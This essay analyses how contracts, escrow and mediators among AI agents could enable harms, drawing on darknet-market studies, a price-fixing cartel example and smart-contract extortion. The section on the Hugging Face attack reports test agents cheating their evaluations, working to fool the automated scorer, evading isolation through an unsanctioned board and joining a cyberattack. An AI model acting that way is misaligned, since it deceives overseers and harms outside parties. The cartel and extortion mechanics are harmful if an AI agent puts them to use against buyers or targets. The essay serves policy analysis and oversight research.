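Two studies of AlphaBay, a very large market that police closed in 2017, measured the difference escrow made. In *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, Andrei and Veltri (2025) analysed about 1.15 million reviews and counted a sale as a fraud if its review contained a word such as "scammer". Sales through escrow had about 21% fewer expected frauds than sales with advance payment. Fraud was rare in either case, and 97.7% of reviews were positive.

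However, less fraud didn't mean more trade. *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) compared drug listings by the same sellers at about the same time. Listings with escrow made 5.4 fewer sales on average than those with advance payment. Escrow was associated with higher sales only for orders above about $1,100. Buyers probably saw little need for escrow on small orders because sellers with good records had too much to lose by cheating. On a large order, a seller could gain more by cheating than their reputation was worth. High-value deals were a small share of all deals but brought in 44% of AlphaBay's drug revenue, so escrow may have mattered a lot to wholesale dealers.

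The evidence on ratings is mixed. NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, summarises a 2017 study in which better-rated sellers charged more and sold faster. But *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on price or lowered it. In the paper's own data from a later market, Silk Road 3.1, ratings affected prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription ones. Buyers of prescription drugs could judge quality partly from the manufacturer's packaging and markings, so they needed the seller's record less.

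Dispute resolution seems to have worked less well. Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, read 160 complaints from Darkode, an invitation-only forum where a few hundred members traded malicious software and related services. Any member could post evidence or comment, and some discussions turned into insults. Only 23.1% of complaints reached a clear outcome, usually a ban or a repayment. Most of the accused were guests or people of unknown status, so the process may have been more useful for screening newcomers than for recovering money. Darkode still lasted from 2007 until police closed it in 2015.

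These studies compare sellers, listings or complaints within markets that already had some of these features, so they can't show how much trade there would have been without those features. They do show that people can sustain a large harmful trade with fairly crude infrastructure.

The main weakness of these markets was that traders had to rely on whoever ran them. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, one of the two largest, suddenly closed it and took the money in escrow. Police could also seize a site and everything it held. An escrow program on a blockchain that no single party controls would reduce both risks for drug dealers as well as for honest traders.

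### A cartel with an enforceable contract

Collusion can turn lawful trade into a harm as well. Suppose two companies' agents sell translations of the same kind of manual, and each translation costs $100 to produce. Ten buyers want one. Eight would pay $200 and two would pay at most $180. Each seller charges either $200 or $160, and buyers go to the cheaper seller or divide equally if the prices match. The first seller's profit comes first in each cell:

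| | Second seller charges $200 | Second seller charges $160 |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges $200 | $400, $400 | $0, $600 |
| First seller charges $160 | $600, $0 | $300, $300 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers. Each does better at $160 whatever the other charges, so each ends up with $300 when both could have had $400. The price stays down because they fail to cooperate.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which a seller that charges $160 pays the other $350:

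| | Second seller charges $200 | Second seller charges $160 |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges $200 | $400, $400 | $350, $250 |
| First seller charges $160 | $250, $350 | $300, $300 |

Each seller now does better by charging $200, whatever the other does. The contract has the same form as the one that made both sides honest in the translation deal, and works for the same reason. Together the sellers gain $200. The buyers lose $360, because eight pay $40 more and the other two, who would each have gained $20, no longer buy. The cartel therefore destroys $160 of value as well as moving money from buyers to sellers.

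A contract system might enforce a price-fixing agreement more easily than a promise of good work, because any program can read a published price, while judging a translation takes an expert. Sellers in an ordinary cartel can cheat by giving secret discounts, and courts won't enforce their agreement. Under AP2, each sale produces a signed record of the price, which helps protect the buyer in a dispute. A cartel could require its members to show one another these records, which would expose secret discounts and help keep prices high.

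The theorem that contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can each sustain a better outcome also applies to the two sellers' cartel, because "better" means better for the players, and the sellers are the only players in the pricing game. Their cartel would score 1 on CoopEval's scale, which means full cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues expect the benefits of cooperation to outweigh such harms if the ability to cooperate is widespread. In this example, the ten buyers could use the same contract system to pay the sellers to keep competing. The cartel is worth $200 to the sellers and costs the buyers $360, so a payment of $280 would leave both groups better off than the cartel would. But the buyers would be paying $280 for competition they had for free before the contract system existed. They would also have to organise themselves, and each would prefer to let the other nine pay. Two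 sellers can reach an agreement more easily than ten buyers can, and agreement would be harder still with thousands of buyers.

Pricing software already raises similar concerns. Dafoe and colleagues cite researchers who argue that it may make collusion more likely even when companies don't communicate, and Sun and colleagues mention collusive pricing at petrol stations and on shopping sites. How contracts and mediators affect collusion between language-model agents is still unknown, and Tewolde lists the question as ongoing work. CoopEval's results can't answer it, because its games include nobody outside the group whom the players could harm, and an agent that cooperates in them might be just as willing to join a cartel.

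### Threats and the race to commit

Commitment devices can make threats believable, just as they do promises. Suppose a seller's agent has a copy of a buyer's confidential manual and demands $150 not to publish it. Publication would cost the buyer $200 and would cost the seller $20 in lost business. Without a commitment device, the buyer can refuse, because the seller would then lose $20 by publishing and gain nothing.

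But the seller could first lock $50 in a smart contract that returns the money only if the buyer pays or the manual appears online. If the buyer then refuses, the seller loses $20 by publishing and $50 by doing nothing, so it will publish. The buyer is therefore better off paying the $150. The seller gains by making its own options worse if the buyer refuses, as a driver in the game of chicken gains by locking the steering wheel.

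*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to expect promises to benefit more than threats. Complex commitments are hard to verify, so the other side often has to help check them. A trading partner will help because it wants the deal, but the target of a threat has no reason to. A kidnapper, for instance, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

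This protection fails when the device is simple. A program that destroys a deposit unless the manual appears online is easy to understand, and a public registry makes it hard for the target to deny having seen it. The essay notes that crude automatic devices are better suited to destructive threats than to detailed trade agreements. They also respond badly to surprises. Unusual weather has brought automated nuclear warning and response systems close to triggering launches.

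The buyer could protect itself by committing first. If it had already locked up $300 that it would lose by paying any ransom, the seller would gain nothing from the threat. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other, which can be damaging even in ordinary bargaining. Suppose two agents can create $100 by trading and would normally split it equally. Before they talk, each can bind itself to reject any share below $90. The table shows what one agent gets.

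| This agent | Other agent waits | Other agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | $50 | $10 |
| Commits | $90 | $0 |

If neither agent can see what the other has done, one equilibrium is for each to commit with 80% probability. Committing is then worth 0.2 × $90, or $18. Waiting is worth 0.2 × $50 + 0.8 × $10, which is also $18, so neither agent gains by changing. Both commit in 64% of cases and get nothing. On average, each gets $18 instead of the $50 it would get if commitment were impossible.

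If the agents can see each other's commitments, the faster one gets $90 and the slower one $10. Sun and colleagues expect agents in real systems to compete to be first. An agent might flood the network with traffic so that a mediator never receives the other side's commitment. The operators who decide the order of transactions on a blockchain could also sell first place to the highest bidder.

A registry could prevent this race by enforcing a demand only if the other party has accepted it. But a complete ban on one-sided commitments would stop the buyer from committing never to pay a ransom, and would rule out the spending limits that protect users from their own agents. Requiring consent also would not prevent cartels, because the only parties who need to consent are the cartel's members.

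### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against an outsider without any contract. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, and had tried to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents still exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. Three investigators then spent six days at OpenAI for the report.

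Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that the agents found a general way to cheat on their tests within four hours, then spent days working together to get the automated scorer to accept the results. They also pooled what they learned, and one agent later used another's discovery in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that agents delegated work to each other, and that some accepted failing their own tests to help the group.

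These agents needed enforceable promises much less than strangers' agents would, because they came from one developer, faced similar tests and often put the group's success ahead of their own. Their problem was mostly coordination, and a message board can be enough for that. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether escrow or contracts would help rival companies' agents cause harm together.

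It is better evidence about what agents can do as a group. The agents could divide up a large project and build on one another's discoveries, which isolated agents can't do. The board had this effect without anyone retraining a model.

It is harder to say how much the board contributed, because the agents also had considerable skill in cybersecurity, a way to reach the internet and impossible tasks that gave them a reason to cheat. A single agent might have managed the attack alone, or hundreds might have failed without the board. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks, in a safe copy of the original setting, with and without the board. Access to the board probably wasn't enough to make an agent join the attack, since about 500 of the agents that used it didn't.

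Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill in ordinary communication may favour cooperation over coercion, because an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. This option protects the agents on the channel, but it did not protect Hugging Face, which was not on it.

### Rules on which contracts to enforce

The most direct remedy is to refuse to enforce harmful agreements, as courts do with price-fixing. A contract platform could reject any term that penalises a seller for charging customers less. This rule would block the simple cartel described above, but sellers could disguise the penalty as a fine for "poor quality" and have a cooperative evaluator impose it on any seller that cuts its price. A strict filter would also block some lawful contracts, since many of them mention prices.

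Rules against extortion may be easier to introduce than rules against cartels. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests adding a basic rule against aggression to any shared system for verifying commitments, and argues that most members would want it because extortion makes them worse off on average. A rule against cartels lacks this support from the sellers it would bind, so it probably has to come from a government or from an operator that also answers to buyers.

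Either kind of rule needs somebody who can refuse a contract. The operator of an ordinary platform can refuse one, but a blockchain open to everyone will run almost any valid program. Governments could still punish the companies that sign a harmful contract, if they can find them.

### Identity checks and open records

A platform could admit only agents whose owners it has verified, which would make offenders easier to find. The platform or a registry it trusts would have to run the checks. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical defence against collusion because agents can easily use false identities. Even reliable checks would not stop two well-known companies from forming a cartel, though a regulator would know whom to fine.

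Drug markets also show that traders and regulators need different kinds of identification. Sellers there used cryptographic keys that let customers recognise them without learning their real names. An agent registry that recorded only such keys could support a good reputation system while giving the police almost no information about who was behind each agent.

Letting regulators inspect contracts and sales could expose a cartel that looks innocent to any single buyer. Publishing these records on a blockchain would need no central operator, but it would also let cartel members check one another's prices. Showing individual sales only to regulators would be safer, but someone would then have to store the records and control access to them.

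Regulators would also have to interpret what they received. METR's investigators concluded that people could not have read the records of the Hugging Face case in the time available. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one. A regulator that used agents to search millions of contracts would have the same trouble knowing whether their analysis was honest, and might need to check a random sample by hand.

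### Mechanism cards

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each kind of cooperation infrastructure, like the documents AI companies publish to describe their models. The card would list what the mechanism needs to work, what its designers can prove about it, the version they tested, its performance and any safety failures they saw. For contracts, it might include the high average in CoopEval and the assumption of perfect enforcement behind that average.

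Anyone can write or check a card, so this remedy doesn't depend on a central operator. Cards can't stop anyone from using a dangerous mechanism, but they help platforms choose among designs and give regulators something to ask for before a design spreads.

A useful card would also have to report effects on people outside the agreement, which requires different tests. In the pricing game, researchers could add buyers who can't sign the sellers' contract and record what happens to them. In the example above, a score based on the sellers alone would rise from 0 to 1, while the combined gains of buyers and sellers would fall by $160.

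The remedies that can block a contract or exclude an agent mostly depend on a central operator, who can also contribute to the harm. The people who ran the drug markets had full power to set rules, check sellers and keep records, and they used it to make the trade work better. An operator's power protects outsiders only if they, or a government acting for them, can hold the operator to account.
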